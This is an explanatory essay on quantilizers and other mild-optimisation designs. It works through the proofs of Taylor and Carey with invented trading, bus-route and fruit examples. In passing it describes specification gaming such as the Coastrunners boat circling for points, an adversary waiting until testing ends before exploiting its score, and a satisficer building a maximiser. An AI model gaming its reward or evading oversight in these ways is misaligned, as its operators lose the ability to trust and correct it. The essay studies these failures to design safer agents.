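# What limited optimisation gives up when the utility function leaves out things of value

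## Utility functions that leave things out, and agents that do not maximise

A utility function gives a number to every possible outcome of an agent's actions, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The textbook rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists use this model to describe people. Researchers in artificial intelligence also use it as a design, in which they write down the goal as a utility function and build a system that finds the highest-scoring action. The design goes wrong when the function leaves out something its writers care about, and several proposals respond by having the agent deliberately stop short of the highest-scoring action. Such an agent may do less damage, but it may also miss good outcomes, including some that the utility function left out.

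In the abstract of her 2016 paper *Quantilizers*, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* announcement, Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a stock-trading agent to illustrate the damage an incomplete utility function can do. The agent's utility function counts the money it wins but has no term for market crashes. If the most profitable sequence of trades makes its money by causing a crash, the agent carries it out without any wish to hurt anyone.

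Now suppose the market is already falling in a panic. The agent could halt the fall by buying steadily for an hour, which would spare several pension funds a forced sale. It would profit from doing so, but less than if it waited for prices to reach the bottom. Its utility function leaves out the pension funds, so it waits, and they lose as much as they would have if the agent had never existed.

### Overrated and underrated outcomes

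Both cases involve the same three quantities. *Measured utility*, U, is the score that the operators give the agent and that the agent acts on; many writers call it the proxy. *Omitted value*, I, is whatever people care about that the measured utility leaves out. It is an omitted benefit when positive and an omitted harm when negative. *True utility*, V, is the sum of the two:

V = U + I

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an agent's performance into an explicit reward and an implicit reward, written I, that the agent does not know.

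An agent that sees only U can rate a bad outcome too high, as with the crash, or a good one too low, as with the pension funds. Which error it has made depends on where zero lies on the scale of omitted value. A natural choice for zero is the outcome in which the agent does nothing. On that scale, the crash has a large negative I and the rescue has a large positive I. Omissions do harm only when they differ between actions, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the ranking.

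Overrating has well-known examples. Carey cites a system that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners and maximised its score by travelling in a small circle and repeatedly hitting the same boost, without finishing the race. In other experiments, simulated creatures selected for speed achieved it by evolving large legs and falling over.

Searching harder for a high score makes this error worse. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, separates four mechanisms behind the law, two of which matter most here. The first comes from selection alone. A coach who drafts basketball players only by height will get some able players, but fewer than the general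 link between height and ability led him to expect, because selecting for extreme height also selects players whose height overstates their ability. The second occurs when the search leaves the range in which the score and the goal were correlated. Taylor's forum post *Another view of quantilizers* gives the example of a paperclip factory. More paperclips usually mean a more useful factory, but a factory that makes an extremely high number of them is probably bad for its owner. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which a further rise in measured utility lowers true utility.

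Whether and how soon that stage arrives depends on the distribution of gaps between the score and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the tails of this distribution are critical. If the distribution is long-tailed, meaning that very large gaps are uncommon but not extremely rare, optimising the score can work against the goal.

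Selecting actions by score makes an agent pass over underrated actions as well as favour overrated ones. An action whose benefits are mostly missing from U ranks too low, and the harder an agent selects on U, the less likely it is to choose that action. One widely discussed design for weaker selection dependably helps with only one of these errors, although weaker selection seems as if it should help with both.

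### Maximisers, imitators and quantilizers

A *maximiser* always takes the action with the highest expected measured utility. The alternatives also need a *base distribution* D, a probability distribution over actions that the operators trust to be fairly safe. The usual suggestion is to weight each action by how likely a person would be to take it. An *imitator* draws its action directly from D, so with this choice of D it takes each action as often as a person would.

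A *quantilizer* lies between the two. It ranks the actions by expected measured utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution D, and draws at random from those in proportion to D. A 0.1-quantilizer picks a random action from the top 10%. With q = 1 it is an imitator, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches an agent that always takes the best-scoring action to which D gives any probability. Quantilizing is a form of *mild optimisation*, the general name for designs that deliberately stop short of maximising. Another form is satisficing, which means settling for an action that is good enough.

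MIRI describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The utility function steers it towards useful results by routes a person might not have found, while the base distribution keeps it near safe, predictable routes. For example, an AI system meant to cure cancer might have a utility function that rewards lower cancer rates. One way to lower them is to raise the rate of some other terminal illness, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. A base distribution built from human behaviour gives that plan almost no probability, so the quantilizer is unlikely to adopt it. For the same reason, it is unlikely to adopt an excellent cure that no human researcher would have thought to try.

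All of this depends on the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. It is a good theoretical tool because it is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Ten trades and an eleventh

Suppose the base distribution contains ten trades, each with probability 0.1, and trade n earns n thousand dollars. Measured utility is the profit in thousands of dollars, so trade 1 scores 1 and trade 10 scores 10. Of these ten, only trades 4 and 10 have effects that measured utility omits. Trade 4 is steady buying that halts a panic, an omitted benefit of +20. Trade 10 relies on a burst of orders that unsettles other investors, an omitted harm of −2. An eleventh trade crashes the market. It scores 50 and carries an omitted harm of −1,000,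 and its base probability is zero because no human trader in this example would place it.

The maximiser takes trade 11, for a measured utility of 50 and a true utility of −950. The imitator takes each of the first ten trades one time in ten. Its average profit is 5.5 and its average omitted value is (20 − 2)/10 = 1.8, so its average true utility is 7.3.

The 0.1-quantilizer starts at the top of the ranking and collects trades until their base probabilities add up to 0.1. Trade 11 adds nothing because its probability is zero. Trade 10 reaches 0.1 by itself, so the quantilizer always takes it, for a measured utility of 10 and a true utility of 8. Because the list is so short, the random draw has only one candidate, and the agent behaves like a maximiser restricted to what people do. A 0.2-quantilizer would choose between trades 9 and 10 with equal probability, for an average true utility of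 8.5.

The protection against overrated actions does not depend on that zero. Suppose one human trader in ten thousand would place trade 11. The trade is now in the top tenth, so the 0.1-quantilizer places it one time in a thousand, ten times the human rate. No action's probability can rise by a larger factor, because the quantilizer keeps a tenth of the distribution and rescales it to sum to one. The expected harm from any omission can therefore rise at most tenfold, or a hundredfold for a 0.01-quantilizer, a bound that Taylor proved. Trade 10 reaches the tenfold limit, with an expected omitted harm of 0.2 for the imitator and 2 for the quantilizer.

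*Embedded Agency* compares the base distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. If the heap has a thousand apples, a random pick from the hundred best-looking is rotten at most one time in a hundred. Someone who always picks the best-looking apple is certain to get the rotten one if the rot makes it look best. The operators need good reason to think that the heap as a whole is sound, but they don't need to know whether any particular apple is.

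The arithmetic limits how often a quantilizer can take an underrated action, but it sets no minimum. A 0.1-quantilizer can take trade 4 at most ten times as often as a person would. Here it never takes the trade, because trade 4 falls outside the top tenth. The imitator happens to take this trade, the rescue, one time in ten, which is worth 2 on average. The quantilizer takes it only when q exceeds 0.6. At q = 0.7 it takes the trade one time in seven, and its average true utility reaches about 9.6, the highest at any setting. The operators could not learn this from the scores, because average measured utility falls from 10 at q = 0.1 to 7 at q = 0.7.

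Quantilizing is not inherently biased against omitted benefits. Its effect on them depends on how they relate to measured utility near the top of the ranking, which the design does not control. If the +20 belonged to trade 10, the 0.1-quantilizer would collect it every time, ten times as often as the imitator. If omitted benefits were unrelated to profit, the two agents would collect the same amount on average.

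### Forgone compared with what

A *forgone benefit* is value that a different available policy would have produced, so the term means little unless we name that policy. The table compares the 0.1-quantilizer's choice, trade 10 with its true utility of 8, with the choices of three other agents: the maximiser, the imitator, and an agent that knows the true utility and takes the action where it is highest. The last two columns change only trade 11, which becomes an ingenious strategy that earns 50 and harms nobody. Its base probability is still zero.

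| Comparison policy | Its V if trade 11 causes a crash | Quantilizer's gain or loss | Its V if trade 11 is harmless | Quantilizer's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | −950 | +958 | 50 | −42 |
| Imitator | 7.3 | +0.7 | 7.3 | +0.7 |
| Agent that knew V | 24 | −16 | 50 | −42 |

The quantilizer makes the same choice in both worlds. In the world with the crash, it does vastly better than the maximiser and falls 16 short of the agent that knew the true utility. In the world without a crash, it does far worse than both but slightly better than the imitator. The second world also matters in practice. Carey notes that designers sometimes value the odd solutions that optimisers find, and MIRI concedes in its announcement that agents which avoid extraordinary strategies reduce both the benefits and the risks of very capable AI.

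The losses have different causes. The shortfall of 16 comes from missing the pension-fund rescue, which the maximiser would have missed too. That loss is mainly due to the utility function, so it is not a sound objection to quantilizers in particular. The loss of 42 in the world without a crash comes from the limit on optimisation, because the measured utility ranked the best trade first and only that limit kept the agent from taking it.

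The quantilizer earns 4.5 more in profit than the imitator but gives up 3.8 in omitted value, so its overall gain is small. If the rescue had been worth 30 instead of 20, the imitator would have come out ahead, with no change in any score that the agent or its operators could see.

These numbers are invented, and finding out how much a limited agent gives up outside such examples takes proof and measurement. The operators may also be able to recover some of the loss. If the agent is *corrigible*, meaning that it lets them shut it down or change its goals, they can stop it, add the missing term to its measured utility and restart it. Such a change, made after seeing how the agent behaves, is a *utility revision*. Revision depends on somebody noticing that a term is missing. A crash is in the newspapers the next morning, but a panic that the agent could have halted looks like any other panic,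 so the operators have no particular reason to review the trades it did not make. This leaves three questions: how large the loss is, and against which comparison; whether shutdown and revision recover it; and what happens to the benefits that nobody thought to measure.

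## What the proofs about quantilizers guarantee for omitted harms and omitted benefits

The limit on how far a quantilizer can raise omitted harm follows from a few lines of algebra, as does the less obvious result that this guarantee weakens once omitted benefits are possible. It is harder to tell which of the assumptions fit a real task.

### Why omitted harm rises by a factor of at most 1/q

Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Since the quantilizer rescales the top fraction of D to sum to one, an action well inside that fraction ends up with Q(a) = D(a)/q. An action on the boundary may keep only part of its probability, and everything ranked lower gets zero. So for every action,

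Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the omitted harm of action a, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) preserves the inequality, and adding up over all the actions gives Taylor's bound:

E_Q[h] ≤ E_D[h]/q

E_Q is the average over the quantilizer's choices, and E_D is the average over choices drawn from the base distribution. The bound is relative to E_D[h], so it is informative only if the operators have some idea of how large E_D[h] is.

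The cap on probabilities also answers an old objection to agents that settle for "good enough". Such an agent might build a maximiser to do the work, since that is a very effective way to reach a satisfactory score. MIRI points out that a quantilizer can avoid this. If people almost never hand their decisions to a maximiser, the quantilizer will rarely do so either, even where that would score highest.

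The proof needs h to be non-negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The same calculation therefore gives an upper bound on omitted benefits but no lower bound above zero.

### Why no other agent under the same limit scores higher

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer achieves the most measured utility of any agent that satisfies such a bound. Suppose the operators require the agent's expected harm to be at most 1/q times that of D, whatever the omitted harms turn out to be. If a single action a does one unit of harm and all the others do none, the expected harm is the probability of taking a, so the requirement caps that probability at D(a)/q. Any action could be the harmful one, so the cap applies to them all. Conversely, the proof of the bound shows that an agent that stays within all the caps meets the requirement for every harm function, so the requirement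 and the caps are equivalent.

To get the highest average score under the caps, the agent gives the top-scoring action as much probability as its cap allows, then does the same for the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to one. An agent that does this is a quantilizer. Any other allocation gives some probability to a lower-scoring action while a higher-scoring one is still below its cap, and moving that probability to the higher-scoring action would raise the average. In the list of ten trades, a permitted factor of five caps each trade at a probability of 0.5, so trades 9 and 10 get half each. The agent randomises only because the caps stop it from always choosing trade 10.

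An action that D never takes has a cap of zero. Carey applies this to designs that add a score for resembling human behaviour to the measured utility and then pick the single action with the highest total. Where actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, each single action has a base probability of zero. Any fixed choice therefore exceeds its cap, and the harm it might do has no limit.

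"Optimal" in this theorem means highest in measured utility, which doesn't include omitted benefits. For example, Taylor suggested in 2015 that the cost of an action be the amount by which its true utility falls short of that of doing nothing, or zero if the action is better than doing nothing. Under this definition, the steady buying that spares the pension funds has the same cost, zero, as a trade that makes a small profit and helps nobody.

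Her 2016 paper offers a variant, "targeted-impact" quantilization, that might recover some of what ordinary quantilizers give up. As MIRI describes it, the designers require low impact only within a restricted domain, so the agent might gain a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximising without a proportional rise in harm. The designers would have to choose the domain well, and a harm that nobody thought of could fall outside it.

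### Harms and benefits that cancel

In 2015, Taylor raised a harder problem called "butterfly effects". Most ordinary actions may be very good or very bad because of long chains of accidental consequences. For example, a trader who leaves the office a minute late may prevent a road death or cause one. If so, people's ordinary behaviour has a high expected harm and an equally high expected benefit, which cancel out. A quantilizer based on that behaviour may keep most of the harm and lose the benefit.

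Suppose half of all ordinary trades have distant effects worth +1,000 and the other half −1,000. The human average is zero, but the average harm is 500 if beneficial trades count as zero. Taylor's bound for a 0.1-quantilizer is ten times that, or 5,000, which is too high to exclude any outcome because no trade does more than 1,000 of harm. If the most profitable tenth of trades has the same even mix, the quantilizer loses nothing on average. If 55% of that tenth are harmful, it loses an average of 100 in omitted value, far more than it could earn back in a market where the best ordinary trade makes 10.

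How serious this is depends on what the agent can predict. The theorems concern expected harm, and for a human trader the expected distant effect of leaving late is about zero, because nobody can predict which departure times will turn out well and which will lead to a death. Taylor had in mind a superintelligence that could. If such an agent foresaw that some actions would lead to a factory fire and so raise the price of a competitor's shares, and its utility function counted only profit, it would rank those actions highly. The harm to the fire's victims would not affect the ranking.

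Taylor left open how serious this problem is in practice and how to reduce it. MIRI reports that her 2016 paper shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in such cases, where actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### How a ceiling on omitted benefits enters the guarantee

Carey models omitted benefits explicitly. He assumes that the demonstrators' behaviour has an expected omitted value of at least −k, for some known k. He reasons that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions must show it in the demonstrations. He then asks which strategy has the highest minimum true utility under his assumptions.

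The answer depends on how good or bad an omission can be. Suppose first that no action has an omitted value above some ceiling c. Each action then has a shortfall, c − I(a), which is never negative, so Taylor's bound applies to it. Under D the average shortfall is at most c + k. Under the quantilizer it is therefore at most (c + k)/q. Subtracting this from c gives the lowest possible omitted value:

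E_Q[I] ≥ c − (c + k)/q = −k/q − c(1 − q)/q

Adding the measured utility gives Carey's guarantee:

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

If the utility function can omit only harms, the ceiling c is 0, so the last term is zero and the result is Taylor's original guarantee. Raising the ceiling by one unit lowers the guarantee by (1 − q)/q, which is 9 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 99 for a 0.01-quantilizer.

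The possibility of extra benefits weakens the guarantee because k limits only the net omitted value of human behaviour. Large benefits from actions that the quantilizer drops can offset large harms from actions that it keeps, so the human average looks acceptable. This is the butterfly problem again, but here the additional harm can be quantified. In the worst case, every dropped action has an omitted value of c, which allows c(1 − q) of additional expected harm among the top actions, and the quantilizer multiplies that harm by 1/q.

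Moving the zero point of omitted value doesn't change the guarantee. If the operators measure omitted value as a shortfall from c, so that every omission becomes a harm, human behaviour scores c lower on the new scale.

Carey proves that when omitted value has a ceiling but no floor, some quantilizer has a guarantee at least as good as that of any other strategy. That quantilizer may turn out to be the one with q = 1, which is the imitator. Comparing the guarantees for the two shows that a smaller q is worthwhile only if

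E_Q[U] − E_D[U] > (k + c)(1/q − 1)

To have a better guarantee than imitation, a 0.1-quantilizer must therefore beat the human average in measured utility by more than 9(k + c). It can do so when some fairly common actions score far above average, but not when nearly all actions score about the same, because there is then little to gain. If measured utility has a maximum and k or c is positive, imitation has the better guarantee once q is small enough, because the required gain grows without limit as q approaches zero.

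### The same agents under four assumptions

Suppose the average measured utility under D is 5, the average over the top tenth is 12, and the best action scores 14. People take this best action one time in ten thousand. Let k be 0.5, and assume no action does more than 10 units of omitted harm. For now, assume there are no omitted benefits.

The 0.1-quantilizer has the highest guarantee, 12 − 0.5/0.1 = 7, compared with 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 for the imitator and 14 − 10 = 4 for the maximiser. The maximiser's guarantee is lowest because its one chosen action might do the full 10 units of harm, and people take that action so rarely that the harm would barely raise their average.

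If omitted benefits are allowed up to a ceiling of c, Carey's formula lowers the quantilizer's guarantee by 9 for each unit of c. The guarantee equals the imitator's when c is about 0.28 and falls to 2 when c is about 0.56. It falls no further because, in the worst case, every action in the top tenth then does the maximum harm of 10. The imitator and the maximiser keep their guarantees of 4.5 and 4, so the quantilizer's is now the lowest of the three. All three agents get exactly their guaranteed utility in a world where every action in the top tenth has an omitted value of −10 and every other action has one of about +0.56. The average omitted value under D is then −0.5, as the assumption requires, and the true utilities are 2 for the quantilizer, 4.5 for the imitator and 4 for the maximiser.

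Carey's theorems show that this pattern is general when omitted harms are bounded but omitted benefits are not. If no action does more than L units of omitted harm, the maximiser is guaranteed its top score minus L, and the imitator is guaranteed its average score minus k. No strategy can guarantee more than the better of the two. A quantilizer that completely excludes even one action can lose L on every action it keeps, because unlimited benefits from the excluded action could bring the human average back up. It then risks the same harm as the maximiser, with lower measured utility to offset it.

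With neither a floor nor a ceiling, only the imitator has any guarantee. Every other strategy takes some action more often than people do and some other action less often. If the first does a huge omitted harm and the second brings a balancing omitted benefit, these effects average zero under human behaviour, but the strategy's average can be arbitrarily low. In the ten-trade example, if trade 10 did 20 units of omitted harm instead of 2, it would exactly balance the +20 of the pension-fund rescue. The imitator's average true utility would be 5.5, and the 0.1-quantilizer, which always takes trade 10, would get −10. If both effects were 2,000 units, the imitator would still average 5.5, but the quantilizer would get −1,990.

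| What the assumptions allow | Guaranteed V, 0.1-quantilizer | Guaranteed V, imitator | Guaranteed V, maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No omitted benefits, unlimited harm | 7 | 4.5 | −4,986 |
| No omitted benefits, harm of at most 10 | 7 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Unlimited benefits, harm of at most 10 | 2 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Unlimited benefits and unlimited harm | none | 4.5 | none |

Taylor designed quantilizers for the situation in the top row, and the case for them there is very strong. The maximiser's figure is −4,986 because an action that people take one time in ten thousand could do 5,000 units of harm without pushing their average below −0.5.

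Better information about people's behaviour could restore the quantilizer's guarantee in the lower rows. Carey's condition concerns the net effect of human actions. If the operators could instead bound the gross harm, which counts the bad effects and ignores the good ones, Taylor's bound would apply directly. If the gross harm averaged at most 0.5, the guarantee of 7 would hold however large the omitted benefits were. A firm's accident book is therefore more useful than its overall record to someone setting up a quantilizer, because the overall record is evidence about the net effect, while the accident book is closer to evidence about the gross harm.

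Even then, the guarantee would cover only harm. If the pension-fund rescue in the original example were worth 1,000 instead of 20, the 0.1-quantilizer would do 97.3 worse than the imitator, and every bound that Taylor proved would still hold.

### When Carey would use one

Carey thought that some of these assumptions were unrealistic for powerful systems. He doubted any model that puts a modest limit on benefits or harms, because human and AI actions can in general bring astronomical amounts of either. He thought the unlimited case was the right one for a fully general autonomous agent, because the demonstrated actions could have complicated effects far into the future. Imitation is then the only strategy with a guarantee, and he found it somewhat reassuring that imitating people is at least safe in theory. But imitation limits what a system can achieve, and he expected it to produce thinking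 that was faster than a person's but no better.

He set out conditions under which quantilizing could still make sense for narrower tasks. A modest improvement on the human demonstrator must be enough. Between them, the utility function and the demonstrations must cover everything important. Measured utility must rise steeply enough among common actions to justify departing from imitation. And the system must not make astronomically large benefits that nobody has noticed less frequent.

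That last condition is the hardest to check. The operators can compare the quantilizer's scores with human scores and examine the demonstrations for accidents, but they can't tell whether a benefit has become rarer if they never noticed it. Carey considered it an open question whether any important task meets all of the conditions, and thought that experiments would have to settle it.

### What happens outside the worst case

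A guarantee describes the worst case that the assumptions allow, and most cases are better. In Carey's experiments, the quantilizers beat the reward-maximising agents on all three tasks, although no theorem guaranteed this. A simple identity shows what determines the outcome in a given case.

Give each action a selection weight, w(a) = Q(a)/D(a). The weight is 1/q for actions in the top fraction and 0 for the rest, with a value in between for an action on the boundary, and its average under D is 1. Averaging over the quantilizer's choices is the same as averaging over D with these weights, so E_Q[I] = E_D[wI]. Subtracting the human average leaves

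E_Q[I] − E_D[I] = Cov_D(w, I)

The right-hand side is the covariance between the weight and the omitted value. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The equation follows from elementary arithmetic and holds for any quantilizer and any kind of omitted value.

Consider a system that proposes new bus routes and whose measured utility is the number of passengers. The base distribution contains the routes that human planners would propose, and q is 0.1. Suppose three things that the city cares about are missing from the score:

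- Busy routes take cars off the road. If the average proposal relieves congestion by 4 units and the average in the top tenth relieves it by 10, the covariance is +6, and the quantilizer collects this omitted benefit without aiming at it.
- Some routes have a pleasant view of the river. If the view has nothing to do with passenger numbers, the average is the same in the top tenth as elsewhere. The covariance is zero, and so is the gain or loss.
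- A few routes reach villages that have no other transport. These carry few passengers. If the average proposal provides 5 units of this benefit and the average in the top tenth only 1, the covariance is −4.

The city gains 2 units of omitted value overall compared with imitating its planners, but the villages suffer a loss that is not visible in the total. The planners could not have predicted the result from q alone, because the same q produced a gain, a loss and no change.

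The setting does limit how large the change can be. The size of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how widely each quantity varies. The weight w has an average of 1, and the average of w² is q × (1/q)² = 1/q, so the standard deviation of w is √(1/q − 1), or slightly less if the quantilizer splits an action on the boundary. The omitted value can therefore rise or fall by at most √(1/q − 1) standard deviations of I. This limit is one standard deviation at q = 0.5, three at q = 0.1 and almost ten at q = 0.01.

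In the worked comparison, the quantilizer's loss reaches this limit exactly in the world where it did worst. Omitted value there has a standard deviation of about 3.17, and the quantilizer's average is 9.5 lower than the human one, or three standard deviations. A loss that large requires a perfect negative correlation between omitted value and the selection weight. With the same spread and a correlation of −0.2, the quantilizer would lose only 1.9 of omitted value relative to people, and its true utility would be 12 − 0.5 − 1.9 = 9.6, more than twice the imitator's 4.5. The imitator does better only when the correlation is below about −0.74.

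So in a task like this one a quantilizer is usually the better choice, and the worst case alone should not decide the matter. That changes when omitted value varies enormously. If distant effects have a standard deviation of 1,000, as in the butterfly example, a correlation of −0.01 is enough to make a 0.1-quantilizer lose 30 units of omitted value, several times its advantage in measured utility.

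The operators could try to estimate the covariance from records of human behaviour, at least for the kinds of omitted value they know how to measure. But an estimate made at a mild setting may not hold at a stricter one. *Embedded Agency* argues that the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law tend to appear one after another as optimisation gets stronger. The last to appear is the adversarial kind, in which another agent, or a part of the system's own search, exploits the gap between the score and the goal. It is especially hard to detect in advance because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating the score.

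### Repeated decisions

The results so far cover a single decision, but a trading agent makes thousands. If it quantilizes each decision separately, each action can be up to 1/q times as likely as under D. A particular sequence of n actions can then be up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely, which is a factor of ten billion for ten actions at q = 0.1.

This compounding does not weaken the bound if the total harm is the sum of separate harms, one for each decision. Taylor's bound then holds for each term, so the total is still at most 1/q times the human total. The bound can fail when harm depends on a combination of actions. Taylor illustrated this in 2015 with an agent that buys or sells one share every minute, where the base distribution is a coin flip. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the trades happen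 to spell out the source code of a dangerous AI, the computer will start it. Each trade is at most twice as likely as under the coin flip, but the full sequence would be almost impossible under the coin flip.

Taylor's intuition was that separate quantilizing is usually not dangerous, and she did not expect it to produce that sequence. She used the example to show that operators cannot safely assume that the total harm is the sum of the individual harms.

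They could avoid the assumption by having the agent quantilize whole sequences. Taylor compared the two approaches using two games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. The base distribution is uniform and q is one eighth. An agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875. People would do so one time in 64, so if the harm lies entirely in such pairs, the agent's expected harm is 64 times the human level. An agent that quantilizes the pair draws from all pairs that total at least 1.5, and its expected harm is at most 8 times the human level. Its average total score is about 1.67, compared with 1.875 for separate quantilizing and 1 for imitation.

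The sacrifice grows with the number of decisions. Over a hundred such games, quantilizing each one separately earns about 44 points more than imitation. Quantilizing the whole sequence earns only about 5 more, because the total of a hundred random numbers is rarely far from its average. Keeping the factor of 8 for the whole sequence gives up nearly nine tenths of the improvement in measured utility. If the operators assume that harm depends on the situations the agent passes through, they can choose something in between and limit only how much more time the agent spends in each situation than a person would. But the description of a situation must then include everything the harm depends on, which in Taylor's example means the other computer's record.

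Repeated decisions can also destroy an omitted benefit that a single decision would barely affect. The pension-fund rescue takes an hour of steady buying. Suppose a human trader who has started it carries on with probability 0.99 each minute, and stopping always scores slightly higher than buying. A 0.1-quantilizer that decides afresh every minute samples from the top-scoring tenth of the trader's probability distribution. That tenth consists of the 0.01 probability of stopping and 0.09 of buying, so the quantilizer carries on with probability 0.9. Over sixty minutes, the human completes the rescue about 55% of the time and the quantilizer about once in 550 attempts.

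## What other ways of limiting optimisation give up

A quantilizer limits how much more often the agent may take an action than a person would. Designers can instead limit the score the agent aims for, how far its behaviour departs from the base distribution, its effect on the world or how far ahead it plans. These limits differ in what they guarantee about harms the utility function leaves out, and in which of the omitted benefits they lose.

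### Accepting any action above a threshold

A satisficer accepts any action whose expected measured utility reaches a threshold. The rule guarantees only that score and doesn't determine which acceptable action the agent takes, so satisficers with the same threshold can behave very differently. In the trading example, a threshold of 4 allows trades 4 to 11. An agent that searches upwards from the smallest profit stops at trade 4, which halts the panic and gives a true utility of 24. An agent that searches downwards from the largest profit stops at trade 11 and crashes the market.

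A satisficer that draws from the acceptable actions in proportion to D is a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of D that reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 4, that share is 0.7, the best setting in the example. But the operators set the threshold rather than q, so as they raise it, q falls and the protection weakens. If one human trader in ten thousand would place trade 11 and the operators ask for a profit of 50, which only trade 11 reaches, q is 0.0001 and the agent places that trade every time.

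A threshold removes the reward for going further, which can leave room for things the score omits. In the discussion under *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post by Carey, one reader considered a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores. With a suitable pass mark, good teachers are confident of passing, so they can stop teaching to the test. The reader conceded that this assumes the teachers care to some degree about real learning. An agent that acts only on U has no such concern, so although it gains nothing by exceeding the threshold, it has no reason to use the room this leaves to help pension funds.

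The worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser goes back at least to Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. The maximiser would forgo any benefit its utility function leaves out if providing that benefit would lower its measured utility.

Quantilizers are less well protected against running a maximiser in jobs where people regularly use maximisers. If a logistics planner runs an optimising program on a tenth of her tasks, a 0.1-quantilizer modelled on her can run one on every task. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the quantilizing rule when it improves itself or builds new agents.

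### Low impact in a chosen domain

With Taylor's targeted-impact quantilization, the designers of the cancer system might protect everything except cancer rates and let the system change those as much as it can. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post about building quantilizers from language models, questions whether this method differs from ordinary quantilization. Its author found that the derivations of both end in the same condition, so they seem to produce the same algorithm, and asked where the improvement comes from.

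The doubt seems justified, because the quantilizer's cap also applies to the outcome the designers want. If human researchers would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding a cure, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance, whichever domain the designers protect.

To do better, the agent would have to exceed the cap on some individual actions. It could sort actions into groups that have the same effect on the protected domain, cap the probability of each group, and take the highest-scoring action within each group. Taylor's bound would still hold for harms inside the protected domain. Within each group, however, the agent would miss benefits that the utility function omits, just as a plain maximiser does.

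### Setting the limit from the reliability of the score

Taylor's theorems leave the choice of q to the operators. In 2023 Jeremy Gillen proposed *soft optimisation*, which derives the strength of optimisation from evidence about how far U can be trusted. In its simplest version, the operators estimate the average size of the gap between measured and true utility on ordinary actions, ignoring its sign:

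ε = E_D|I|

They can estimate ε by comparing U with careful human judgements of a sample of actions that they did not use in constructing U. Since the gap is never negative, the argument behind Taylor's bound applies to it and gives

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − ε/q

The operators choose the q that makes the right-hand side largest. A smaller q raises the first term and increases the deduction.

In the ten-trade example, the gaps are 20 for the pension-fund rescue and 2 for the trade that unsettles investors, so ε is 22/10 = 2.2. The guarantee is −12 at q = 0.1, about 3.9 at q = 0.7 and 3.3 for the imitator. It is highest at q = 0.7, which happens to be the setting with the highest true utility. Under this rule, the agent optimises harder when U is more accurate. If U were ten times more accurate, with an ε of 0.22, the rule would choose q = 0.2.

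Because ε doesn't depend on the sign, a large omitted benefit makes the agent optimise less, just as a large omitted harm does, but the agent may still miss the benefit. If the +20 belonged to trade 2 instead of trade 4, ε and q would stay the same, but trade 2 would fall outside the top 70%. The agent's average true utility would then be 6.7, below the imitator's 7.3.

A worse problem arises if the people who judge the sample never think of the pension funds. They then see only the gap of 2 and estimate ε at 0.2, so the rule chooses q = 0.2. The agent stops halting panics, and its average true utility falls from 9.6 to 8.5. When people miss a benefit, U looks more reliable than it is, so the agent optimises harder and is more likely to lose that benefit.

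Gillen also worked out a version in which the agent has a probability distribution over possible utility functions. The best policy then sometimes discards the highest-scoring actions as well as the low-scoring ones, because the estimates for the highest-scoring actions are too noisy to rely on. The best policy is therefore not always a quantilizer.

### Aiming for target levels

An agent can also aim for an acceptable range. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tracks several quantities and keeps their expected totals inside a set chosen by the user, called an aspiration. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score. One example is an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

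At each step, the algorithm picks one candidate action freely from everything available, and others that would push the expected totals in different directions. It then chooses among them at random, with probabilities that keep the expected totals on target and favour the freely picked action as much as the target allows. The agent is proven to always fulfil a feasible aspiration if the world is finite and never returns to an earlier state, and the agent knows its transition probabilities.

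The guarantee covers only the expected totals of the listed quantities. Suppose the trading agent's operators ask for an average profit of 6. Placing trade 6 every time meets the target, with a true utility of 6. Placing trade 4 two-thirds of the time and trade 10 otherwise also meets it, and the average true utility is about 18.7 because the agent usually halts the panic. Placing the market-crashing trade 11 five times in 49 and trade 1 otherwise meets it too, but the average true utility is −96. This design has no base distribution to make trade 11 rare.

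Dima and colleagues therefore suggest using the freedom to choose among adequate actions to make the agent safer, for instance by favouring actions close to what people do. They also point out that choosing at random among these actions is itself a safeguard, since a random action is very unlikely to be unusually harmful. However, it is just as unlikely to be unusually beneficial.

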